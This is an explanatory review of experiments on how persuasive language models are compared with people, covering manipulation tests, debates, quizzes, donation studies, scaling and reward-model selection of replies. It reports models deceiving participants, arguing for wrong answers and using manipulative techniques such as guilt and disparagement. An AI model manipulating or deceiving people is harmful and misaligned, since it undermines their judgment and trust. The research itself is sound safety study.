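Google DeepMind has tested its own models on paid participants since at least 2023. *Gemini* (2023), the report on the first models of that name, describes one-to-one conversations in which the models tried to persuade or deceive people. The report on an open model, *Gemma 2* (2024), gives results for four such tests:

- In Charm Offensive, the participant and the model played old friends catching up, to test how well the model built rapport. The largest Gemma 2 model did better than the first Gemini models.
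- Hidden Agenda tested deception. Gemma 2 did not differ significantly from Gemini.
- In Money Talks, the model tried to get the participant to donate as much as possible. None of the models did significantly better than simply asking for a donation without any conversation.
- Web of Lies measured whether the model could shift beliefs about factual questions. The models were worse than human persuaders at convincing people of wrong answers.

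A test with about 100 participants could easily have missed moderate effects. The later results with conspiracy theories and quiz questions are much stronger. Newer models may be one reason, but the questions, prompts and participants also differed.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need extra protection. A model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough to make severe, large-scale harm more likely. Version 3.1 of the framework, published in April 2026, still includes this threshold.

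Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the first published test against this threshold. Of 610 participants in the UK, some talked to a model that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use, and others read cards with one-sided arguments. The researchers measured changes in opinion and willingness to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the cards on most measures but not significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative techniques more often than the older model, with no sign that this made it more effective. The company concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

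In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published nine studies that extended this design to finance and health, and to the US and India. In the finance studies, participants believed they were trying out an investment platform. They divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a similar sum in their own currency) between a safe fund and a risky one, and the model pushed them towards one of the two. Afterwards, they were led to believe they could stake a real bonus on their choice.

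The model was most effective in finance. People who talked to it were more likely than those who read cards to change sides, to become more convinced of their choice and to invest the bonus. On public policy it changed opinions and won signatures, but did not significantly increase donations. It was least effective on health, where people found it repetitive and less knowledgeable. The cards in the health studies were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users, and this made them harder to outperform.

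These studies help separate the effects of manipulation from those of ordinary argument. On public policy, telling the model to use manipulative techniques worked about as well as telling it not to deceive. On the other topics, the manipulative prompt sometimes worked better. It strengthened more people's investment preferences and led more people to change their choice of food supplement. Manipulation may therefore help more on some topics than on others.

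Participants were less likely to go along with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it disparaged other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. The model may have appealed to guilt because a participant was already resisting.

Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on nearly every measure, so a test in one country may not show how a model affects people elsewhere. The studies also can't measure anything close to the severe harm that the threshold concerns, because participants risked a few pounds and chose between products that didn't exist. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, acknowledges that behaviour in these controlled studies does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

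### What researchers may do to consenting participants

Researchers who deceive people have to get their consent first and tell them the truth afterwards. Both requirements affect the results.

A consent form can't fully describe the deception without spoiling the experiment, so researchers give a general warning. Costello and colleagues told participants that information in the study might not be accurate. Jones and colleagues wrote in their consent form that some deception was necessary and that an explanation would follow. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots with hidden incentives, used fictional everyday scenarios and told participants in the consent form that the researchers would not describe every detail at the start.

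Such warnings could make people more suspicious than they would be at home, and the experiments would then underestimate how well deception works. But people who trust a university to keep them safe may instead let their guard down. Researchers can't easily measure which effect is larger, because a comparison group without any warning would not have given informed consent.

Participants also can't protect themselves as they normally would. Akbulut and colleagues did not let people leave the browser window, because a quick search would have shown that the charities were invented. At home, people who doubt a chatbot's investment tip can look up the fund or ask a friend.

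Everyone in the bunking groups received a correction before leaving, so the experiments measured what people believed minutes after the conversation, but not what they would have believed a month later without the correction. Researchers can track the effects of accurate persuasion for as long as participants keep answering, but tracking a false belief this way would require deliberately leaving people misinformed.

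The strongest restriction is on the stakes. Researchers can put a small bonus at risk, but not someone's savings or medical treatment, and they can't deliberately recruit people in a crisis to see whether they are easier to exploit. King writes that Google DeepMind is looking for an ethical way to test manipulation of deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be more susceptible. In the conspiracy experiments, the correction worked on people who started out undecided, and it may not work as well on beliefs that matter more to them.

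## Do models persuade better than people do?

In experiments up to early 2025, language models and people were about equally persuasive on average. Newer models have since out-persuaded champion debaters and professional canvassers in typed conversations. These models wrote far more than a person can in the same time, which seems to account for much of their lead.

### The average of seven studies

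Hölbling and colleagues searched five databases for experiments that compared models and people directly. Of 112 papers, only seven had a suitable design and enough data. These seven contain twelve comparisons with 17,422 participants. They include the studies of the GPT-3 propaganda articles and the messages about smoking and assault weapons.

On average, the models were ahead of people by 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a slider with a standard deviation of 30, that would be a lead of 0.6 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 2.8.

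The average difference between models and people was near zero, but models did better in some set-ups and worse in others. About 76% of the variation among the twelve results was beyond what chance would produce (a figure called I²).

Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the variation between studies could be explained by the model, the topic, or whether the persuader held a conversation or wrote a static message. None of these features made a significant difference on its own, but the three together in one equation accounted for 82% of the variation. According to this equation, models do better relative to people in conversations than in static messages, and better on health than on politics.

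The equation estimates six numbers from only twelve results, so the researchers warn that it may fit closely by chance. It also implies that, after accounting for topic and format, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are more persuasive relative to people than GPT-4 is, which is hard to believe.

The experiments also didn't vary the three features independently. Every GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 result comes from static messages, and every Claude result comes from conversations. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its messages were about health. The equation therefore can't reliably separate the effect of conversation from the effects of topic and model.

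*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) takes the equation at face value and uses it to explain why newer models now persuade better than people in live conversation. That explanation may be right, but the seven studies can't support it, because the search for papers ended in May 2025 and the newest model in them was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Debates against GPT-4

Two of the twelve results come from debates held between December 2023 and April 2024. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) had 900 Americans debate either another participant or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The software assigned sides at random. Participants had four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion, and rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

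In half of the debates, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The prompt told GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing. The table compares each kind of opponent with a human opponent who did not receive this information.

| Opponent | Odds of agreeing more with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
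|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Person with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only GPT-4 with personal data was clearly more persuasive than a person without it.

#### What 81.2% and 64.4% mean

Suppose that 40% of people who debate a person rate their agreement with their opponent at 4 or higher afterward (an invented number). The odds of agreement are then 40 to 60. Raising those odds by 81.2% brings the share to about 55%, so about 15 more people in every 100 would agree with their opponent.

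Salvi and colleagues also write that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than people 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. Suppose we repeatedly picked at random one participant who debated this version of GPT-4 and one who debated a person. The participant who debated GPT-4 would have been persuaded more in about 64 of every 100 pairs that didn't tie. If GPT-4 and people were equally persuasive, the figure would be 50.

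The 64.4% figure restates the first result, because 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) ≈ 0.644. The confidence interval converts to roughly 56% to 72%. Ties are probably common on a five-point scale, so the figure may leave out many comparisons. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 changed the minds of 64% of its opponents.

In a simpler analysis of averages, GPT-4 led by 0.36 points on the scale from 1 to 5. That is equivalent to 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with an interval from 3 to 15.

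#### The correction, and the human side of the debates

The original paper concluded that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports an error in the calculation behind that conclusion. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data than without, but the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the difference could be due to chance. Each kind of opponent took part in only 150 debates, too few to settle the question.

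The human debaters received a flat payment of €2.50 and no reward for persuading anyone. Those given personal data also had only a few minutes to read and use it. Many argued for a side they didn't believe in, though this probably doesn't explain the result. When Salvi and colleagues kept only debates in which the opponent argued for their own opinion, GPT-4 with personal data was still ahead, although the estimate was very imprecise.

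Participants also had to argue, which is a less obvious problem with the experiment. With every kind of opponent except GPT-4 with personal data, they tended to move away from the opponent and towards the side they had just defended. So the experiment partly measured how well a persuader can overcome the effect of someone's own arguments. This differs from a campaign's bot chatting with voters, most of whom haven't just spent ten minutes defending the other side.

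### A quiz with bonuses for persuaders

People may argue better when they have something to gain. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* describes a quiz in February 2025 in which persuaders competed for money. The first version was titled *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. A second experiment with another model explains why the new title is more cautious.

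In the first experiment, 888 Americans answered ten questions with two options each. Some worked alone, some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about each question, and some chatted with one of 354 human persuaders. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Some wrong options were made up. For example, one question asked which civilisation had no written language, the Inca or the fictional "Shiamesh".

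The 50 most persuasive people received £10 on top of their £5 fee. Quiz takers could also earn £10 for being among the most accurate, so they had a reason not to be fooled.

| | Alone | With a person | With Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the persuader argued for the right one | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Right answers when the persuader argued for the wrong one | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |
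| Followed a persuader who argued for the right answer | | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Followed a persuader who argued for the wrong answer | | 35.4% | 45.7% |

Following the persuader is not quite the same as being right here, because some questions were about future events, such as the temperature in New York two weeks later, and the persuader knew only the recent trend for those.

Many quiz takers who followed a truthful persuader would have been right anyway, so it is more informative to compare their group's accuracy with that of people who worked alone. When arguing for correct answers, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points and human persuaders raised it by 7.8. When arguing for wrong answers, Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, about twice the 7.8-point drop caused by human persuaders.

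Claude's advantage over people is less certain when arguing for right answers. After the researchers removed the questions that almost everyone or almost no one got right on their own, Claude still persuaded more people of right answers, but the difference of 2.7 points could be due to chance. Its lead of about 10 points in arguing for wrong answers remained.

#### DeepSeek and the shrinking lead

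The second experiment tested DeepSeek v3 but had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with the people from the first experiment, on the types of question used in both. DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive when it argued for wrong answers (34.7% to 28.2%), but not when it argued for right answers or overall. This comparison is weaker evidence than the results for Claude, because the two groups of quiz takers joined at different times and were not randomly assigned.

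The models' lead also shrank during the quiz. Claude's lead over the human persuaders fell by about 1 point per question, from about 13 points at the start to about 4 by the tenth question. DeepSeek's lead fell from 7 points to zero by the end. The human persuaders did equally well throughout.

The decline came mainly from questions on which the models argued for the wrong answer. After staying at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, quiz takers followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Quiz takers who had the same experience with a human persuader were no less likely to follow that person later.

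Jones and colleagues found no such learning among participants who never saw the correct answers. The difference may be due to how easy some of the quiz questions were. One asked who the first person on the moon was, and someone who knows the answer can tell that a persuader is wrong without feedback from the researchers.

The bonuses do not seem to have made the human persuaders try very hard. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with 70 for Claude and 51 for DeepSeek, although each chat lasted at least two minutes. Only about one persuader in seven could win the £10. The quiz shows that Claude can persuade better than ordinary people who have a modest incentive, but a professional persuader would probably have used the time better.

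### Models against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues gave human persuaders a much better chance. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 typed conversations and 6,923 participants to persuade. They published the results in June 2026 and revised them in November. Some of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

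Three of the experiments measured opinions about ten British policies. The debaters chose these by voting for the policies they expected to argue for most persuasively, and everyone else argued for the same ten. The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were instructed to persuade by giving information, while people could argue however they liked.

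The human persuaders came from four groups:

- The random lay people were workers from Prolific, chosen to resemble the British population. They had no time to prepare.
- The selected lay people had done well in a tournament. Over three weeks and four rounds, 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations with strangers, and the researchers invited roughly the most persuasive tenth to face the models.
- The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in the job.
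- The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. They included four world champions and had competed for nearly nine years on average.

| Group | People | Pay and bonuses | Preparation | Persuasive effect | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 extra for the best 10% | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Selected lay people | 87 | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
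| Canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

A person as persuasive as the models would have earned a £15 bonus for each conversation, and less persuasive people earned proportionately less. The debaters earned £8.50 on average, so they were a little more than half as persuasive as the models.

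All four leads are too large to be due to chance. The smallest, over the debaters, has a confidence interval from 3.1 to 6.1 points. These figures pool the three experiments, in which the models moved opinions by about 12.9 points. The debaters were 6.0 points behind the models in their own experiment, which were slightly more persuasive than the models overall.

The debaters moved opinions nearly twice as far as the random lay people, so human skill could affect the results in this experiment. But the canvassers did no better than lay people who had won a few rounds of a tournament. The canvassers had no paid research time and no bonus per conversation, and arguing about policy in a chat window differs from raising money for a charity. The table therefore doesn't show which profession is most persuasive.

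Models also did much better than people at persuading opponents of a policy. The models converted 48% of opponents, compared with 24% to 34% for the human persuaders, depending on the group.

#### Could some individuals beat the models?

A group average could hide a few exceptional persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments separately, with a second estimate for debaters after coaching. None of the 318 estimates was above the models' average. The highest was for a coached debater, who moved opinions by 9.9 points, 4.0 points less than the models' average.

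These individual estimates are uncertain because a typical debater held only about 18 conversations, so a few unusually stubborn participants could lower a good persuader's score. The statistical method allows for this by pulling each estimate towards the group's average, but that also makes an outstanding person look more ordinary. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the models' average. If every persuader had been as good as the models, chance alone would have produced about 16, so these three are not evidence that anyone was better than the models.

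The models were more persuasive than people on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Their lead was larger among participants who began with a low opinion of the policy. It was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial support and 3.7 at the 75th, where support had less room to increase. The lead was also somewhat larger among participants who knew little about the issue.

### Coaching the debaters

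People often improve by studying the opponent that beat them, and in board games players have become better after exposure to superhuman AI. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore invited the debaters back, and 43 of the 56 returned. In two sessions of four hours, they used a coaching tool that let them:

- chat with the model that had beaten them and read its prompt;
- read their own earlier conversations, with a note of how far each had moved the participant's opinion;
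- pick any moment in those conversations and see what the model would have written instead.

The debaters then argued for the same policies again. By this time they had done about 16 hours of paid preparation and held about 25 practice or experimental conversations. They wrote messages 19% longer than before and made 54% more factual claims, apparently because they had noticed what the models were doing.

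The eight-hour course hardly helped the debaters, raising their persuasive effect by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. They were the most persuasive human group in the study, at 9.7 points above the control group, but were still 4.1 points behind the models. A longer course might help more, since eight hours is little compared with nine years of debating. But the 54% increase in claims amounted to only 1.6 more per conversation. The models made about 37 claims per conversation, which is probably more than a person could type even with more coaching.

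### Limiting the models to human length and speed

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models began to answer in less than a second and wrote 294 words. Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much these differences in speed and length mattered by making some of the models wait 92 seconds on average before replying and telling them to write about 51 words.

Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target every day. If *E* is the length they wanted on average, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already finished, the next day's target is

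(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

Suppose the goal is 51 words per message and a model has averaged 60 over the first third of its conversations. Its new target is (51 − 20) / (2/3) = 46.5 words, which would bring the overall average back to 51. The limited models averaged 55 words per message, close to the coached debaters' 59.

With these limits, the models were no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. In the same experiment, models without the limits were 4.2 points more persuasive than models with them.

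#### Parity of skill?

Whether this result shows equal skill depends on what counts as skill in persuasion. If it means choosing and wording arguments well, equal length and speed are fair conditions, and the models and debaters performed nearly equally. The interval suggests that a difference of more than about 2 points is unlikely. But these were champion debaters who had trained for weeks and picked their own topics. Judging by the effects of the different groups, the limited models were still about twice as persuasive as the random lay people.

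If skill means how far a persuader can move someone in a conversation, the limit removes part of that skill. To write 300 relevant words at once, a persuader has to recall the evidence and fit it to what the other person has just said, as well as type fast. We would consider a debater who could do that a better debater. The unlimited comparison is also more useful to a campaign or a regulator, since nobody who deploys a persuasive model has to slow it down.

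The experiment therefore shows that the models' advantage over experts depends on writing more or faster. That can still be a real advantage, but the experiment gives no sign that models argue better than experts within the same limits. Writing more probably helps because it lets a model make more factual claims. Since the researchers restricted length and speed together, they can't say which mattered more.

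They also didn't try the reverse, raising the debaters' throughput. The chat software blocked pasting to prevent anyone from using AI-written answers, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. With three weeks' notice and ten known topics, a debater could otherwise have prepared long answers to the most likely objections and pasted them in. Campaign staff can do that, so the experiment may exaggerate their disadvantage.

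#### Length in the other comparisons

Length may also help explain why earlier comparisons disagree.

| Comparison | Words by the model | Words by people | Who was more persuasive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages about a smoking ban and assault weapons | about 200 | about 200 | No clear difference |
| Debates, GPT-4 without personal data | fewer than people | more than GPT-4 | No clear difference |
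| Debates, GPT-4 with personal data | fewer than people | more than GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Quiz, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70 per question | 14 per question | Claude |
| Quiz, DeepSeek v3 | 51 per question | 14 per question | DeepSeek, but only for wrong answers |
| Policy conversations, unlimited models against debaters | 294 per message | 54 per message | Models |
| Policy conversations, limited models against coached debaters | 55 per message | 59 per message | No difference |

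In most rows of the table, models are more persuasive than people when they write much more, and about equally persuasive otherwise. GPT-4 with personal data is an exception, because it beat people even though its prompt limited it to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. GPT-4 also did better than the political consultants on right-leaning messages, although both had the same word limit. The experiments differ in too many other ways for the table to prove that length is responsible, but the pattern is consistent with the result of the one experiment that deliberately varied length and speed.

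### Donations to Save the Children

The fourth experiment tested whether the models' advantage extends to persuading people to donate money. Hackenburg and colleagues chose Save the Children as the cause, which suited the canvassers because their firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen AppcoUK canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6. They were again paid £140 an hour, with prizes of up to £1,000.

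The conversations lasted about ten minutes, and participants then decided how much of their £1 bonus to donate.

| | Extra donation compared with the control group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.3 pence | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Canvassers | 6.6 pence | 1.5 to 11.6 |
| Difference | 14.7 pence | 11.3 to 18.1 |

Claude's lead over the canvassers was 14.7 percentage points of the £1 bonus. The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude, and those who gave also gave more. These figures come from the revised analysis and replace the earlier estimate of 17 pence for Claude.

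The result is more impressive than a shift on a slider, because participants gave up money they could have kept and the canvassers were arguing for a cause their firm knew well. But the sums were tiny, whereas AppcoUK's donors gave an average of about £36 each, and people may want to trust whoever is asking before they give that much. Linch (2026) similarly argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that we may learn little about real donations from gifts of fractions of a pound.

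The canvassers also couldn't use their voice or appearance. They may be better at fundraising in person than in a chat window, while Claude was using the medium it was trained for. The experiment supports the claim that a model can replace a canvasser in a text chat about a small donation, but not that it would raise more money on a doorstep.

### Other settings and other experts

Speech could change the comparison in either direction. People talk several times faster than the debaters typed, which was about 34 words a minute. A model on the telephone has to speak slowly enough for a listener to follow, so it would lose much of its advantage in how much it can say. If the limited text conversations are a guide, a good human speaker could be as persuasive as the model.

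People may also build rapport more easily when they speak, but this may matter less than one might expect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which skilled, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. In their own text conversations, human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, shared values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts. This evidence is indirect, and none of the experiments described here compared a speaking model with a speaking expert.

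All the persuaders in the expert comparison were strangers to the participants. People often change their minds because of a friend, a doctor or a colleague, and messages between friends can be unusually effective. Someone they have trusted for years might persuade them more easily than a model could, however well it writes. This limits how far the result generalizes to human persuasion, but it matters less for a campaign that has to contact thousands of strangers.

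Debaters and canvassers are also only two kinds of expert. Competitive debaters usually try to impress judges, who don't have to change their own opinions. Experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, and the researchers acknowledge not testing them. The strongest counterargument is that four quite different human groups all fell short by at least 4.6 points, so another kind of expert would have to be much better than all of them to catch up in the same kind of conversation.

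The advantage also concerns a single conversation with someone who has agreed to take part, and most of the conversation's effect had faded when the researchers asked again months later. Linch thinks that AI persuasion is still somewhere between an average person and an average professional if it includes building relationships, attracting attention and inventing ideologies, which these experiments did not test. This estimate rests mainly on an impression that AI persuasion has had little visible effect in the world, which could also be because few people have yet used models in that way. The estimate is compatible with models beating debaters in a 14-minute chat, because a champion debater may also be bad at starting a movement.

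## Do larger and newer models persuade more?

Larger models tend to persuade people more, but each further gain takes much more computation than the last. In the UK study of about 77,000 people, models trained with ten times as much computation moved opinions about 1.6 points further. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by more than twice that, although the researchers believed they were the same size.

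### What a scaling trend is

A scaling trend is a regular relationship between a model's size and how well it does something. One measure of size is the number of parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its replies. Another is the amount of computation used in training, which also depends on how much text the model learned from. As models grow, they usually get better at predicting text, and many other abilities improve too.

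Persuasion could follow the same pattern, since a larger model has learned more facts and writes more coherently. But performance on some tasks levels off or gets worse as models grow. Persuasion also depends on the person being persuaded, and if most people will change their views only so much in ten minutes, a better model may not be able to change them further.

The answer affects who could run a persuasive campaign. If size matters most, the few organisations with access to the largest models have the advantage. If post-training matters most, a group with little money might take a model that anyone can download and make it persuasive. Post-training is the training that developers apply after a model has learned from its main body of text, and it shapes how the model responds.

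### Single messages by 24 models

In April and May 2024, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 models on ten American policy issues, including affirmative action and health care for veterans. The models wrote 720 messages of about 150 to 250 words. The 25,982 American participants each read a message by a model or a human researcher, or read nothing, and then gave their opinion. *PNAS* published the study in 2025 as *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*.

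The smallest model had roughly 70 million parameters, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). The largest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are unknown. The researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each, and the results hardly changed when they assumed a trillion. They gave all the downloadable models the same post-training, so that differences in post-training would not be mistaken for effects of size.

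A message by a model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 points. Persuasiveness rose by 1.26 points (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.87) each time the natural logarithm of the parameter count rose by one. On a logarithmic scale, equal steps stand for equal multiples, so the gain from ten times as many parameters is always the same:

1.26 × ln(10) ≈ 2.9 points

Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds 2.9 points, and so does going from 10 billion to 100 billion, although the second step takes ten times as many extra parameters.

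Persuasiveness may level off even sooner than this formula implies. Under the formula, a model with 300 billion parameters should be 4.7 points more persuasive than one with 7 billion, but GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly more persuasive than Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion. However, the estimates for single models are imprecise, and allowing the line to bend did not significantly improve its fit. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human researchers.

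#### Coherence and staying on topic

Larger models seem to have persuaded more because their messages were more often legible, on the assigned issue and in favor of the assigned side. Hackenburg and colleagues scored each message out of 3 on these criteria. Models that averaged 2 or less had no detectable persuasive effect, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Length, reading difficulty, variety of vocabulary, and moral and emotional language did not reliably predict persuasiveness.

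After the researchers adjusted for this score, the effect of size shrank towards zero and was no longer significant. GPT-3 had a similar problem in the propaganda experiment, where two of its articles missed the point. In another experiment described in the survey, the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, was worse than larger ones at making its writing more or less persuasive when told to.

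The largest models already had perfect scores on this measure, so they could not improve on it. According to Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, making a model bigger helps little once it can write a readable and relevant 200-word argument.

The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and size and score rose together across the 24 models, which makes their effects hard to separate. Larger models did persuade more, and the analysis suggests this was because they more reliably did what the prompt asked. If this explanation is right, the advantage of size should disappear once every model can do the task. It might last longer in conversation, where a model also has to follow the other person's reasoning and answer objections.

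### Conversations with models of different sizes

For the UK study, Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by effective compute, the estimated number of arithmetic operations in a model's main training. For the downloadable models, the estimate works out at six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training text. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

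6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about 5,000 times as much as the smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B.

| Models | Extra persuasion for ten times the compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 models | 1.59 pp | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Models with identical post-training | 1.83 pp | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 pp | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The middle row is the best evidence about size. The researchers trained these models themselves on the same 100,000 general conversations, none of them chosen for persuasion, so differences in post-training can't explain the trend. Llama's effect rose from 5.2 points with 8 billion parameters to 8.0 with 70 billion and 8.7 with 405 billion, while the smallest Qwen model's effect was 1.2 points. Llama's gain from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters was about half of what the trend predicts. A curve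 fitted these models slightly better than a straight line, but the difference was not significant.

The developers' own versions showed no reliable trend. Each company trains its models differently, which can hide an effect of size, and errors in the size estimates could hide it too. The estimate for GPT-4.5, for example, relies on industry insiders' remarks that it took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4.

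The two slopes don't support Hackenburg and colleagues' suggestion that size may matter more in conversation than in single messages. The slope for messages is steeper, at 2.9 points for ten times as many parameters. But the comparison is rough, because the slope for conversation is measured by compute instead of parameters. If larger models also learned from more text, ten times the parameters took more than ten times the compute. The message study also included models too small to write coherently, and their poor results make its slope steeper.

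### What ten or a hundred times more compute would add

The trend makes it possible to estimate how persuasive a larger model would be. If *k* is the factor by which compute grows, the expected gain is

1.59 × log₁₀(*k*)

The leading models of early 2025 moved opinions by about 10.6 points. The table applies each of the three slopes to them.

| Slope | Gain from 10 times the compute | Gain from 100 times the compute |
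|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.6 pp | 3.2 pp |
| Identical post-training | 1.8 pp | 3.7 pp |
| Developers' own post-training | 0.3 pp | 0.6 pp |

At the slope for all models, a hundredfold increase would raise the effect from 10.6 to about 13.8 points. The interval for this gain of about 3.2 points is 2.1 to 4.3, but it only covers uncertainty about the slope. The estimate also assumes that the slope stays the same far beyond the largest model tested and that people's opinions can still shift further.

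The calculation also assumes that the slope for all models applies to the leading commercial ones. That is doubtful, because the slope for the commercial models alone is close to zero and too uncertain to forecast from. With that slope, the interval for a hundredfold increase runs from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 3.7. The calculation also leaves out improvements in post-training, which developers usually change along with size.

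### Two versions of GPT-4o

The UK study tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. The older version moved opinions by 8.6 points and the newer one by 11.8. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two directly across all conditions of their third study, the difference was 3.5 points, slightly more than the predicted gain from a hundred times the compute.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance in one sample. The first two studies also tested the August version, with different participants and partly different issues, and its effect was between 8.4 and 8.6 points every time. The newer version was also more persuasive than two models that were probably much larger, GPT-4.5 (10.5 points) and Grok-3 (9.1).

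The researchers attribute the gap to post-training because they believe the two versions are the same size. This is a reasonable assumption, but OpenAI has not published the size of either. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B, whose size is known, allows a similar comparison. It moved opinions by 6.3 points with the researchers' general post-training and by 8.7 points with Alibaba's own.

Neither comparison shows which part of the post-training made the difference. As far as outsiders know, the developers were trying to make a better assistant, and greater persuasiveness may have been a side effect.

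### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. They tried two methods, separately and together, on the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

The first method, supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model to imitate successful conversations:

1. The researchers took conversations from their first study, in which they had measured each participant's opinion before and after.
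2. They selected about 9,000 of the most persuasive.
3. They trained Llama on these, adjusting its parameters so that it became more likely to write similar replies.

Imitation added only 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance. One possible reason is that a conversation can succeed because the participant was easy to persuade. Copying the model's half of such a conversation would not help persuade anyone else.

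The second method leaves the persuader as it is and adds a second model, called a reward model, to choose its replies:

1. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move, given the conversation so far.
2. Each time a participant wrote something, the persuader drafted at least 12 possible replies.
3. The reward model predicted the effect of each draft.
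4. The software sent the draft with the highest prediction and discarded the rest.

This method worked much better, at least for the downloadable models.

| Models | Effect without the reward model | Gain from the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, both sizes | 7.3 pp | 2.3 pp |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | about 6 pp | about 3 pp |
| Proprietary models, average of two studies | 9.8 pp | 0.6 pp |

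Hackenburg and colleagues report that the reward model raised Llama 3.1 8B's persuasive effect from about 6 to about 9 points, making it at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. Based on the trend among models with identical post-training, a 3-point gain would otherwise take more than 40 times as much compute.

For the proprietary models, the reward model made no difference in the second study and added 0.8 points in the third, where it chose from 20 drafts. The researchers think these models write more consistent replies, so the best draft is not much better than the rest. A stronger version of the method might achieve more, since all the drafts for a given participant followed the same prompt. The reward model could pick the best story, for example, but couldn't switch from stories to statistics.

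#### How cheap is a persuasive small model?

In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that fine-tuning can make very small, widely available models as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. This understates the resources the method needed. Llama 3.1 8B can run on a good laptop, but fine-tuning it on persuasive conversations barely made it more persuasive. The improvement came from the reward model, a version of GPT-4o, so the combined system was not small and depended on OpenAI's service. Avoiding that dependence would require a reward model that users could run themselves, and the study did not test whether a small one would choose replies as well.

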